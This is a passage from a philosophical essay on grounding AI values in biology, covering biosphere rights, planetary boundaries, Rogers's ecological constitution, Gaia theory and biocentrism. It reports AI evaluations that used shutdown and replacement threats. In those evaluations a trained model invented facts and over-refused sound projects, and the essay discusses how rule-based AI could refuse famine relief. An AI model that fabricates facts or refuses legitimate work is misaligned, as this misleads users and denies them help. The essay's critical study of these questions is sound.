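Korecki worries that an AI whose rule came from the rights of the biosphere might harm humanity, for example by killing humans because they destroy the biosphere. He replies that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it can also protect them.

This reply doesn't work, because he has already said that the death of a part need not harm the whole. Foxes and oaks are parts of the biosphere too, and his rule allows individual foxes and oaks to die. The comparison with a body further weakens the reply, since doctors amputate limbs to save patients. An AI that cared only about the biosphere might conclude that other living things could survive without humans, as they did before humans existed.

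The consequentialist derivation is safer because it begins with a ban on harming humans. An AI that protected forests only for people's sake would have no reason to kill people to save the forests. Anyone who prefers the derivation from rights could add the same ban, but it would be a second value with its own justification.

*Teach reality, not ethics* tested whether its trained models put nature before people. The training texts never present human absence or hardship as good, and the researchers removed source material that did. In the test, children will go hungry that night unless the model takes its full quota from an ecologically costly source. Four trained models fed the children at every level of pressure, including when the researchers threatened to shut the model down. The models also fed the children before the training, so the result shows only that the training did no damage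 in an easy case. A harder test would weigh a small benefit to many people against the loss of a species.

### Learning from the biosphere and depending on it

Korecki admits that nobody understands the biosphere well enough to optimise it. Improving one species' chances of survival may harm another. He would rather use AI to study living things, and he points to research that applies machine learning to the sounds of sperm whales. He suggests that if people could understand animals, they could ask what the animals value and design AI accordingly. But even if people understood animals perfectly, they would find that different species want conflicting things, since seals eat fish and killer whales eat seals.

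He also suggests that language models could speak for animals and ecosystems in legal proceedings. People already represent the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017. According to Morris and Peng, who propose training AI on environmental data as well as human feedback, the river has two representatives with a legal duty to act for it. An Indian court also declared two rivers legal persons in 2017 and made serving government officials their guardians, but the Supreme Court suspended the order four months later. A language model might be more independent than those officials, but it would still need an account of what is good for a river. The savannah example shows how much can depend on that account.

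Korecki's most ambitious idea is an AI that depends on the biosphere. He imagines giving it a body that relies on natural cycles to work and decomposes at the end of its life. He says such an AI would have an incentive to protect the biosphere and none to destroy it. The training texts in *Teach reality, not ethics* are meant to have a similar effect.

An AI that depends on the biosphere has a reason to protect only the parts it needs. If it relied on cool water and a stable climate, it could let the savannah's forty species disappear. It would also have a reason to become less dependent, for example by finding artificial substitutes for the natural cycles that sustained it.

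### Earth alignment and planetary boundaries

In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) propose to governments, companies and investors that people should develop and use AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". They say AI should help make production and consumption sustainable, or at least not obstruct this. Access to AI should be fair and should not concentrate power, and AI should support social trust and reliable information.

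Much of their concern is about indirect effects. When a technology makes something cheaper, people often use more of it, which can cancel the environmental gain. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that self-driving technology cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 percent on average. But with manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure included, self-driving electric cars may cause about 8 percent more emissions than ordinary electric ones.

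Gaffney and colleagues say their principle "specifically values the state of the biosphere", but their definition makes clear who is meant to benefit. They don't claim that the Earth has a purpose. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *AI aligned with the planet* restates the principle as a goal of halving emissions every decade, a policy target that isn't in the original definition. Pérez-Ortiz would likewise take AI's goals from national and international agendas, and accepts that objectives in this area are contested.

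Gaffney and colleagues define a stable planet using planetary boundaries, a framework Earth scientists introduced in 2009. It sets a limit for each of nine processes, including climate change, freshwater use and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus. Crossing a limit raises the risk of dangerous change. The 2026 Planetary Health Check, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine. Only the ozone layer and the global level of airborne particles are still within their limits.

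The limits reflect a choice about what to preserve. The framework compares today's Earth with the Holocene, the relatively stable period that began about 11,700 years ago. Life has also thrived in much hotter climates, so biology alone doesn't make the Holocene the correct state of the planet. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* gives an excellent reason to stay within the boundaries, but one based on human interests. It describes the Holocene as the state that enabled civilisations to emerge and flourish, and says that avoiding tipping points is in humanity's self-interest.

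### Rogers's ecological constitution

The ecologist Garry Rogers goes further, proposing to build the boundaries into AI systems as rules they can't override. *Constraining the Technosphere* (Rogers, 2026) bases this on ecocentrism, the principle that humans are members of the biosphere, not its owners. His AI would refuse to produce anything that would push the planet across a boundary or further past one it has already crossed. A language model would write an answer, a second program would translate the answer's recommended actions into logical statements, and a third, called a solver, would check those statements against the rules.

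A test of an unmodified language model helps explain why he wants a separate check. Rogers's *A progress note from Phase One, April 2026* reports the model's response to a proposal, presented as a way to enhance biodiversity, to release an experimental genetic modification and spray herbicide over 50,000 hectares of Californian shrubland. The model explained the dangers well but didn't refuse. Rogers and two AI systems judged its answers to this and five other questions. They agreed only moderately overall, and one of their largest disagreements was over whether the model had recognised a harmful framing. A solver always returns the same result for the same logical statements, but translating a proposal into those statements may require the kind of judgement on which the three differed.

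Among the answers that pass the check, Rogers would train the AI to prefer those with the highest score:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

Each r is a score in one of eight areas, and each w is the weight of that area. Biodiversity and pollution have weights of 0.24 each, agriculture 0.15 and energy 0.14, while the other four share the remaining 0.23. Suppose that restoring a wetland scores +0.5 for biodiversity, −0.5 for agriculture and zero for everything else. The total is 0.12 − 0.075 = +0.045, so the AI favours it. If the weights for biodiversity and agriculture were swapped, the total would be −0.045 and the AI would oppose it.

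Rogers sets the weights according to how badly humanity has overshot the related boundaries. But extinctions and nitrogen pollution have no common unit, so comparing their severity already involves a judgement about how much each matters. Morris and Peng concede that, in their own proposal, combining carbon levels, extinction rates and water loss into one training signal requires "normative judgements that are as consequential as any technical ones".

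Rogers's strict order of priorities causes more trouble than the weights. It puts the integrity of the biosphere first and human survival needs second, alongside the continuation of other life. Suppose a country's harvest has failed and its government asks the AI to plan emergency purchases of nitrogen fertiliser. Humanity has already crossed the nitrogen boundary, and the purchases would push it slightly further past, so on a literal reading the AI must refuse. This is roughly the opposite of what the models did in the test with the hungry children.

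Rogers replies that his ordering is "anti-substrate-collapse, not anti-human", because every human value depends on the biosphere. This reply has the same weakness as the argument that survival must come first because every other good depends on it. One shipment of fertiliser won't destroy the biosphere, but it may save many lives. Rogers accepts that his rules might make an AI refuse too much, and he allows for revising them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, instead propose guiding AI by both social and planetary boundaries, and having it aim for results that are good enough rather than the best possible. The AI would then take the famine into account, although someone would still have to decide what to do when the two sets of limits conflict.

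Rogers openly presents his ecocentrism as a moral view and doesn't derive it from a biological purpose. It also fits awkwardly with his rules, because he takes their limits from a framework designed to define a safe operating space for humanity. A framework designed to keep whales or beetles safe might set different limits. Rogers's *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also offers AI systems a motive of their own, arguing that if the biosphere collapses, "data centers go dark". This appeals to what machines need, much as Korecki's thesis appeals to what humans need.

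### When every measure agrees

Korecki's best defence is that a minimal rule doesn't require a complete theory of harm. Suppose a factory can save a little money by dumping poison in a lake. The lake would support fewer organisms and species, feed fewer people, and have fewer future possibilities. The dumping is harmful by all of these measures, so nobody has to choose between them. An AI could refuse to take part in any project that does serious damage by every reasonable measure when a harmless alternative costs only slightly more. Both people who care about nature for its own sake and people who care only about human welfare could accept this rule.

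The history of environmental treaties gives this defence some support. Morris and Peng argue that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because scientists could measure the damage and trace it to particular chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Governments didn't have to agree on what the atmosphere is for. The Convention on Biological Diversity did much worse. By 2020 the world had fully met none of its twenty targets for the decade, partly because no single indicator measures the loss of biodiversity, which made failure easy to hide.

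An experiment in *Teach reality, not ethics* also provides some evidence that developers can train a model to follow a rule like this. A model played a risk analyst who had to approve or decline building projects and other developments. Twenty-seven of the proposals would have done serious, lasting ecological damage for a modest gain, and each mentioned a cheaper alternative. The researchers told the model that its only measure of success was the amount of financing it approved, and that they would replace it if it missed its target. The original model declined 16 percent of these proposals, while the trained model declined 72 percent. Training also made the model more likely to invent facts and to be too cautious about sound projects. The experiment used only one pair of models.

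The minimal rule still needs a bridge premise, that it is wrong to do great damage for little benefit, but this premise is easy to accept. However, the rule doesn't apply when the benefit is large. It would stop the factory from poisoning the lake, but it wouldn't settle whether to plough the savannah, which would feed 49,000 more people and exterminate forty species. It also wouldn't help much in choosing between the survival policy and the welfare policy. If both required new farmland, the adviser could use the rule to avoid wasteful clearing under either policy, but not to decide which policy was worth the land.

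## Gaia: whether a species or the biosphere has a function

Korecki compares people to the organs of a body, and organs have functions because natural selection shaped bodies. If selection had shaped the biosphere too, the function of forests and plankton might be to keep the planet fit for life, and a species that interfered with this might be malfunctioning. The best-known theory of this kind is the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s.

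### One planet and no offspring

Lovelock's idea began with the composition of Earth's air. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, explains it with a thought experiment. If some of Earth's air were sealed in a container with some surface rock, both would change considerably over ten thousand years, whereas Martian air and rock would stay about the same. Earth's air keeps its composition only because living things constantly replace the gases that react away. The planet has also stayed habitable for about four billion years while the Sun has grown brighter. Lovelock and Margulis proposed that life regulates the atmosphere, much as a body regulates its temperature. According to Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, they thought it as reasonable to ask the function of each gas in the air as to ask the function of fibrinogen, a protein that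 helps blood to clot.

Everyone agrees that life affects the air, but Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, describe a dispute over whether keeping the planet habitable is a function of living processes or a lucky by-product. As an example of a by-product, burrowing earthworms aerate the soil, which benefits plants but isn't why worms evolved to burrow.

In 1981 the biochemist Ford Doolittle objected that natural selection could produce Gaia only if organisms that help to maintain it left more offspring than organisms that don't, and it is hard to see why they would. An alga that used energy to cool the planet would cool it for its competitors too. Richard Dawkins added in 1982 that selection among planets would require a universe full of dead planets whose regulation had failed. The few successful planets would also have to send copies of their life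 to new planets. The only biosphere we know of has not reproduced.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970:

1. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring tend to inherit whatever made their parents succeed or fail.

Nothing in this list mentions organisms, so other things might meet the conditions as well.

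| | Do they differ? | Do the differences affect survival and reproduction? | Do offspring inherit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups | Yes | Often | Only if each new group comes from one or a few old ones |
| Species | Yes | Sometimes, through extinction and splitting | Often, since new species resemble the ones they split from |
| The biosphere | There is only one | There is nothing to compare it with | It has no offspring |

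Bee colonies do well on the third condition because a daughter colony comes from a single mother colony. But a new pond fills with organisms from dozens of older ponds and may not resemble any one of them. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) borrows a phrase from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and says that such communities have "too many parents".

One species can outlast another without any selection among species. Suppose grey squirrels find food more efficiently than red squirrels and eventually replace them. Hermida and Okasha call this species sorting, because the success of individual grey squirrels explains the whole result. In species selection, a trait of the species helps it to last, and competition between individuals doesn't explain why.

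Selection among species may explain why so many animals reproduce sexually. A female who reproduces without males passes on all her genes instead of half, so selection within a species might be expected to eliminate sex. But asexual species may lack the variety to adapt when conditions change, and so die out sooner. Wide geographical ranges might also become common through selection among species, and Hermida and Okasha say a wide range would then have a function for the species, such as protecting it against extinction.

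That concedes something to anyone who thinks a species can have purposes. But the function belongs to the trait, just as pumping blood is the function of the heart and not of the animal. Humanity's wide range might therefore have a function without humanity itself having one.

### Why "for the good of the species" fell out of favour

Biologists often used to explain animal behaviour by saying it was for the good of the species. George Williams's 1966 book did much to end this practice by arguing that biologists should prefer explanations based on selection on genes. Doolittle cites a rule now known as Williams's principle, that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level.

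The main problem with the old explanations is that selection between species is too slow. Imagine a species of bird in which every pair raises two chicks, which leaves enough food for bad years. Then a mutation makes its carriers raise three. If all the chicks survive and inherit their parents' trait, the ratio of three-chick birds to two-chick birds grows by half in every generation, and after ten generations it is nearly 58 times what it was. The birds' restraint would disappear long before the species could die out and a more restrained one could replace it.

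Selection among species can still matter when a trait has a large effect on the species and reduces individual fitness only slightly, or when few mutants arise. But a biologist has to show this case by case, because the fact that a trait would help a species survive is not evidence that it evolved for that reason.

### Daisyworld

Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered the early critics in 1983 with a simple computer model called Daisyworld. Its planet has black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies, which reflect it and cool them. Both grow best at the same temperature. When the planet is too cold, black daisies do better because they are warmer than the ground around them, and their spread warms the planet. When it is too hot, white daisies spread and cool it. The temperature therefore stays fairly steady even as the model's sun gets brighter, without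 any daisy sacrificing itself for the others.

Daisyworld refutes the claim that regulation needs foresight or altruism, but it doesn't show that regulation is likely, because the outcome depends on how Watson and Lovelock set up the daisies. Boyle points out that if white daisies preferred colder conditions than black ones, they would cool the planet, benefit from the cold, spread further and cool it again. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), call Daisyworld a special case because what helps each daisy also happens to steady the planet's temperature. Even there, a selected-effects theorist would say that the function of white petals is to keep the daisy cool, and that cooling the planet is a side effect.

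Later models assume less. In the "Flask" model of Hywel Williams and Tim Lenton, simulated microbes consume some nutrients and excrete others, and mutation changes which ones they can use. A mutant that can live on its neighbours' waste has food that no other microbe is eating, so it spreads. Eventually the microbes recycle every nutrient, although each lineage has spread only by feeding itself. Occasionally a "rebel" strain finds an untapped resource, changes the environment too quickly for the others to adapt, and kills everything. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, complain that evolutionary critics have largely ignored this work. The work is good evidence that natural selection among organisms is compatible with Gaia, but much weaker evidence that recycling is the microbes' function.

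### Selection with only one candidate

In the 1940s the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. Whenever one of its variables left a set range, it rewired itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement. Lenton and colleagues think something similar may have happened to Earth, and call it sequential selection. A new form of life upsets the climate, perhaps freezing nearly the whole planet, and a few survivors in hot springs start again. This repeats until a stable arrangement emerges, which then lasts until something disturbs it.

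Some organisms have to survive each crisis. If every crisis had a 20 percent chance of ending all life, the chance of life surviving five of them would be about 33 percent, and ten about 11 percent. Boyle makes the general objection that the luck required multiplies with each reset. Lenton replies that the odds may improve, because a biosphere that restarts with more kinds of organism has more ways to reach a productive and stable state.

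Whether sequential selection is natural selection depends on a distinction that Levins and Lewontin (1983) draw in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* between two ways a collection can change. Stars evolve because each star goes through the same stages, from birth to burning out, whereas a Darwinian population evolves because the proportions of different individuals change. Hermida and Okasha illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A class of schoolchildren may all be good at music because each child had years of lessons, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The lessons explain why these particular children can play, while the exam explains why the class contains them and not others. Sequential selection resembles the lessons, since it explains how one biosphere came to be as it is.

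Lenton and colleagues also discuss "selection by survival alone", which Doolittle proposed in 2014. For example, a thousand planets might have life, half of them with a feature, such as efficient recycling, that cuts the risk of extinction in each era from 50 percent to 10 percent. After five eras, about 16 of the planets without the feature would still have life, compared with about 295 of those with it. The share of living planets with the feature would have risen from 50 to 95 percent without any planet reproducing. Hermida and Okasha accept this as genuine natural selection, but Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue" of it.

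Doolittle thinks the reasoning extends to a single biosphere, because the longer it lasts, the more time it has to acquire further features that help it last. That may well be true, but the word "selection" depended on a comparison with other planets, which this version drops. Hermida and Okasha add that nobody could test the claim. If a coin slightly biased towards heads is tossed once and lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias or chance was responsible.

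An equation by the geneticist George Price makes the difficulty exact. Let z be some trait, w the fitness of each thing that has it, and a bar over a letter the average across the population. The change in the average trait is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection by how closely the trait is associated with fitness. The second covers changes within members of the population, or between parents and offspring. If the population has one member, nothing varies, so the first term is zero. All change in Gaia therefore falls under the second term, as Lenton acknowledges. He adds that this term can be split again into selection and change among Gaia's parts. Bourrat argues in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* that Gaia can have adaptations on this basis, if natural selection can occur without reproduction. But selection would then occur among ecosystems or nutrient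 cycles, and by Williams's principle any adaptations would belong to them rather than to Gaia.

### The song and the singers

Doolittle has since changed his mind about Gaia. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* proposes a population that selection could act on without requiring other planets. All present life descends from one ancestor, which lived more than 3.5 billion years ago and must have had rivals. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade. Clades can't reproduce, but some outlast others, perhaps because their species are more varied or better at sharing genes. On this view, Gaia's living part is the clade that outlasted the rest. Hermida and Okasha answer that most of the features Gaia theory tries to explain appeared long after the other clades had died out, so competition with those clades can't account for them.

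Doolittle's other proposal, that selection acts on cycles such as the nitrogen cycle, is more promising. Nitrogen passes from the air into living things and back through a series of chemical steps. Many different microbes can perform each step. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, notes that the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted for about 2.7 billion years while the species in it have changed greatly. Doolittle compares the cycle to a song and the microbes to its singers. The cycle lasts because microbes can always make a living by performing part of it, and different versions of a cycle may differ in how well they last.

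Hermida and Okasha object that cycles are hard to count. They overlap, and it is often unclear whether two of them compete or work together. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by using cycles' effects on the climate to tell them apart.

Their main model follows a nutrient with three chemical forms and four species of microbe, A, B, C and D, that convert one form into another. Only some individuals in each species carry a gene for the conversion. The nutrient can complete its cycle through A and B, or through C, D and B. Together, A and B release a by-product that gradually uses up a chemical reservoir. When the reservoir runs out, the climate changes abruptly, and the new climate stunts C. The longer route then collapses and the shorter one takes over.

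This happens even though selection within each species never favours the genes of one route over those of the other. Selection can even strongly favour the losing route's genes right up to their extinction. Small changes in timing can also affect whether a route takes over. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, the shorter route took over when the climate changed ten times more slowly than the biology, but not when it changed twenty times more slowly. After a takeover, the average level of the nutrient fell, so the winning cycle wasn't better for life as a whole.

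A second model gave a rough estimate of 1 in 20 for the chance that all the necessary steps occur together. Boyle and colleagues conclude that such selection probably matters only in rare, major upheavals, and that local selection will still often favour organisms that ruin their own surroundings. The models show that the idea is coherent, but they are not evidence that it happened, because the researchers built the abrupt climate change and the harm to C into them.

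### Who needs natural selection?

Arthur instead describes selection without a population. His example is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing the letters A to Z. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until the right letters come up all at once can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the average wait is at most about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and it never reproduces. Arthur calls this cumulative selection and says it occurs whenever a thing's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier gains. Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the thing is a population and its features are the members' traits.

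Daisyworld, Pando and a neural network in training all qualify on Arthur's account. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah that is one plant with a shared root system. The network qualifies because its settings change in small, partly random steps and settle where they produce fewer errors. Arthur admits that perhaps too many processes qualify. His conditions also assume that the thing doesn't go extinct, which is a large part of what needs explaining about Gaia.

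He doesn't call any of this natural selection, except in the special case. With Wilkinson, he argues that Doolittle is wrong to insist on the label. A theory of Gaia must be consistent with Darwin and with the laws of chemistry, but it need not be derived from them, just as meteorologists don't derive the weather from quantum mechanics. This is sensible advice for earth scientists, but it is less help to anyone who wants Gaia to have a purpose, because the label matters a great deal if functions come from natural selection. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, also give up the claim that Gaia is the kind of thing natural selection acts on, but they maintain that the Earth is an organism. They would need some other account of what makes its parts functional.

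### Functions for things that merely last

Two philosophers have proposed accounts of function that depend less on reproduction. One of them, Frédéric Bouchard, argues that fitness is fundamentally about persistence. The aspen colony Pando has survived for tens of thousands of years by growing new trunks and losing old ones, and he thinks a theory of evolution should let us call it well adapted without counting its offspring.

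Garson's *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016) extends the selected-effects account in the same direction. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped its bearers reproduce more, or simply persist, compared with others in the population. He is thinking of the developing brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive and others disappear, though none of them reproduces. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* reports that he considers the reproduction requirement arbitrary.

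The usual objection to the extended theory is that it gives functions to too many things. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but hardness surely doesn't have the function of resisting erosion. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's stricter view, on which only copies of earlier things can have functions, and argues that Garson's side has no workable notion of a population. Garson has since defined a population as a collection whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks that erode independently aren't a population by this definition, but a boulder and the pebbles it shelters from the waves might be.

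Garson's definition excludes the biosphere, which has no neighbours to affect, but it may well include nutrient cycles. In the model of Boyle and colleagues, one cycle changes the climate and thereby destroys another, which is a very clear case of affecting a rival's chances. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, grant that the extended theory avoids some objections to applying selected effects in ecology. So we can suppose that a cycle's effects on the climate do have the function of keeping that cycle going.

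### The rise of oxygen

Around three billion years ago, some microbes began to split water for photosynthesis, releasing oxygen as waste. Other microbes already cycled nutrients without oxygen, which was poisonous to many of them. In the Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen built up in the air and made most of the planet's surface unsuitable for the older cycles. Boyle and colleagues loosely interpret this as one cycle displacing another.

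Suppose an AI system had been on Earth shortly before that, with instructions to protect the functions of the planet's nutrient cycles. On a theory that defines function by history, the old cycles had functions because they had long outlasted their rivals, and the new oxygen-producing cycle had none yet because it had hardly any history. The AI would have had to suppress the oxygen producers, and there would have been no animals. Because the instructions protect whichever cycle is already established, an AI that arrived a few hundred million years later would have had to defend the oxygen.

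The AI's makers could instead tell it to back whichever cycle will last longest, but a cycle can last without being good for life in general. Boyle says that when one cycle displaces another, the conditions that continue are ones that suit the winning microbes. Lenton and colleagues note that the simplest form of sequential selection doesn't guarantee a living planet, because a lifeless state can also be stable.

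The instructions wouldn't protect much of today's world either. Microbes carry out most of these cycles, and one species can usually take over from another. The forty species that live only on the savannah could disappear under algal ponds while nitrogen and carbon went on circulating. The cycles also don't require the present climate, so they could continue while warming flooded cities. Boyle reports an argument by the Gaia critic Toby Tyrrell that a slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably grow more plant life in total.

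Doolittle says that a species like ours can harm the whole without threatening his view, just as cancer doesn't show that bodies lack adaptations. On that comparison, the biosphere's functions give an AI no reason to protect people, and perhaps a reason to restrain them. People might still have a useful role in the nitrogen cycle, because fertiliser factories now turn nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use. But that role wouldn't make people necessary, since bacteria have done the same for billions of years and could continue without them.

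## Weeds and corkscrews: whether having a function gives moral status

Nitrogen and carbon would keep circulating even if weeds, giraffes and people all disappeared. Anyone who wants to use biology to justify protecting living things may therefore do better to start from individual organisms. Biocentrists start there and give moral weight to every organism, including plants and microbes that feel nothing, and they usually argue from function. If they are right, an AI system that took its values from biology would have a reason to care about weeds.

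### From roots to interests

Gardeners say that weedkiller is bad for weeds, and they don't mean that it is bad for gardeners. The philosopher Paul Taylor took this kind of remark literally. In a passage from 1986 that Dussault (2018) quotes in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, he calls each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that everything it does is directed towards ends. His route from there to morality goes roughly like this:

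1. A weed has ends, chiefly to survive and reproduce.
2. So some things are good for the weed and others are bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.
3. So the weed has interests, or a welfare.
4. Anything with a welfare counts morally for its own sake.
5. So the weed counts morally.

An interest in this sense doesn't require awareness. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, repeats an example from Gary Varner, another biocentrist. Jane reads that vitamin C is good for her and decides to take some. If brain damage later left her unable to think about vitamins, vitamin C would still be in her interest.

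Sceptics answer that a plant needs water only in the way a car needs petrol. To refute this, biocentrists have to show that a weed's ends meet two conditions, which the philosopher John Basl sets out in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*. The ends must be a matter of fact, so that nobody can just assign them, and they must not reduce to the ends of some other being.

Selected-effects theory seems to meet both conditions. On Varner's definition, an organism has a biological interest in whatever helps its parts perform their selected-effects functions. A tree's leaves have the function of photosynthesis, which requires light, so the tree has an interest in sunlight. This follows from the tree's evolutionary history, whether or not people like trees.

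But that theory gives functions to parts, and the argument needs ends that belong to the whole weed. Basl therefore proposes a more careful definition, which Moosavi reports in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Under this definition, something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. The organism has E as an end if and only if there was selection for E among individual organisms in the population it descends from.

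### Basl's dilemma

Basl constructs the best version of biocentrism he can and then argues that it fails. Dunnington, in a review of Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), presents the result as a dilemma. If selection doesn't give things ends, biocentrism is false, because Basl thinks nothing else can give plants a welfare. If selection does give things ends, corkscrews and computers have a welfare too, because people selected corkscrews for pulling corks and computers for calculating. By the fourth step of the biocentrists' argument, they would then also count morally, which hardly anyone believes.

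A biocentrist could insist that only natural selection gives things ends. Basl replies that weeds would then have no ends if God had designed them, even though deliberate design usually seems like the clearest source of purpose.

Groups of organisms raise a similar problem. Selection acts on some groups, such as bee colonies, but rarely on whole species, and Basl holds that it never acts on ecosystems. A biocentrist who relies on selection must therefore give moral status to some groups that nobody had thought of as special, while denying it to most species and to the forests that conservationists most want to protect. Biocentrists can avoid this only if selection acts on organisms alone. Basl examines three families of views about the levels of selection and argues that none of them supports that claim. For example, if selection acts at several levels, some groups have ends too, and if the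 level is only a matter of convention, a weed's ends are not a matter of fact either.

Basl accepts that corkscrews have a welfare but rejects the fourth step. In his view, welfare that comes only from selection carries no moral weight, whether it belongs to a corkscrew or a weed. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, he imagines biologists who could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them. He thinks the experiment would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, even though it would frustrate the ends of a million trees to satisfy human curiosity. Similarly, he thinks someone who doesn't want children may stop their reproductive organs from working, and that the organs' function is no objection.

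These cases show that such interests are easily outweighed, but they could still have some weight. A better test would remove every other consideration. Basl tries this by imagining the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies, and he judges that she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi agrees about the machines but points out that the case doesn't show whether they have interests that don't matter or no interests at all. People who accept the last woman smashing her laptop may still object to her burning down the last forest.

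Others disagree with Basl and grant some moral status to things that merely have a good of their own. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* arranges moral status as a pyramid, with moral agents at the top, sentient beings below them, and these things lower still.

Whether that status helps an AI adviser depends on how much weight it carries. The welfare policy would spare a billion people most of their illness, largely by killing bacteria and parasites, all of which have ends in Basl's sense. An adviser that gave every organism equal weight would have to oppose the policy. Biocentrists needn't weigh all organisms equally. In Holm's example of a garden shed that would shade a cherry tree, the biocentrist claims only that the builder should take the tree into account. But selection gave the malaria parasite and the child it infects their ends in the same way,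 so the reason for ranking the child higher has to come from something other than selection.

### Borrowed ends

Taylor's answer to the corkscrew objection was that a machine's goals are "derivative" while a living thing's are "original". A corkscrew has a purpose only because people want to open bottles.

Basl considers two ways a machine's ends might depend on people. The first is that machines exist only because they are useful to us. But so do crops, and a drought is bad for a field of corn even if the farmer has abandoned it. The second is that we can't explain a machine's ends without mentioning somebody's intentions. But the same can be true of a person whose parent steered them towards a career, and a promotion still benefits that person.

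Synthetic organisms make the reply even harder to defend. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a copy of one bacterium's genome and put it into a cell whose own genome they had removed. Holm doesn't regard this as a radical break with evolution, since the genome was a copy and the rest of the cell had evolved. He therefore imagines Arto, an organism made entirely from lifeless chemicals, like Nguyen's Eve. Arto starts to die when the membrane that controls what enters and leaves its cell stops working. Varner's theory implies that nothing bad has happened to Arto, because it has no ancestors, although the same damage would harm a yeast cell. Varner accepts this result. Anyone who finds it absurd has to grant that something other than natural selection can create interests, and if design can, corkscrews have interests too.

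Moosavi offers a better account of what is borrowed. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because people want to be carried. If an identical car popped into existence in a world without people, it would have no function. A Merino sheep has a borrowed end, growing wool for textiles, but it also has ends, such as staying alive, that don't depend on anyone's use for it. Arto would have ends of its own for the same reason.

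This handles the cases well, but it can't derive value from biological facts that contain none, which is what a biological anchor was supposed to do. Moosavi thinks that calling something a function already presupposes that somebody benefits from it. Eyes are for seeing, for example, and the animal benefits, not the eyes. She argues that no purely causal history could establish that somebody benefits, because an effect isn't good for anybody just because it once helped a thing to exist. Her version of the argument therefore starts with beings that can benefit and uses functions as evidence of where they are.

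### Flames, leaf pores and stings

Holm tries to do without both selection and design by proposing that an organism has an interest in whatever contributes to its self-maintenance. This covers Arto and oncomice, laboratory mice that carry a gene for developing cancer. Breeders selected the gene because it causes cancer, so a theory based on selection seems to imply that the gene is functioning properly when it does so. On Holm's account, cancer is bad for the mouse because it kills the mouse.

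But organisms aren't the only things that maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax for fuel and draws in fresh oxygen. Hurricanes sustain themselves too. Holm could require a system to have distinct parts that maintain one another, which would exclude flames, though he concedes that complex robots might one day qualify. But he prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests, and leaves open whether those interests matter morally. Mossio and Bich (*What makes biological organisation teleological?*, 2017) think the more demanding kind of organisation is very unlikely outside biology, but that ecosystems might have it.

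McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, asks why self-maintenance should matter. People who depend entirely on others aren't harder to harm, and if anything we worry about them more.

McShane mainly objects to the link between interests and history. In one of her cases, a plant's leaf pores release a lot of water because this kept its ancestors cool in a warm, wet climate. The climate then turns cool and dry. The pores still have the function of releasing water, but doing so may now kill the plant. Basl can answer that selection also favoured survival, a more general end that the pores no longer serve. The same answer seems to cover McShane's other case, a helpful new mutation, since a trait with no history of selection can still promote an end that has one.

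But survival isn't the only general end that selection favoured. In a drought, a plant might put all its energy into seeds and die, leaving more offspring than if it had saved itself. McShane calls this a sacrifice of the plant's own good, but selection favoured producing the seeds. Putting survival first in a theory of welfare would mean choosing between two ends that selection produced together.

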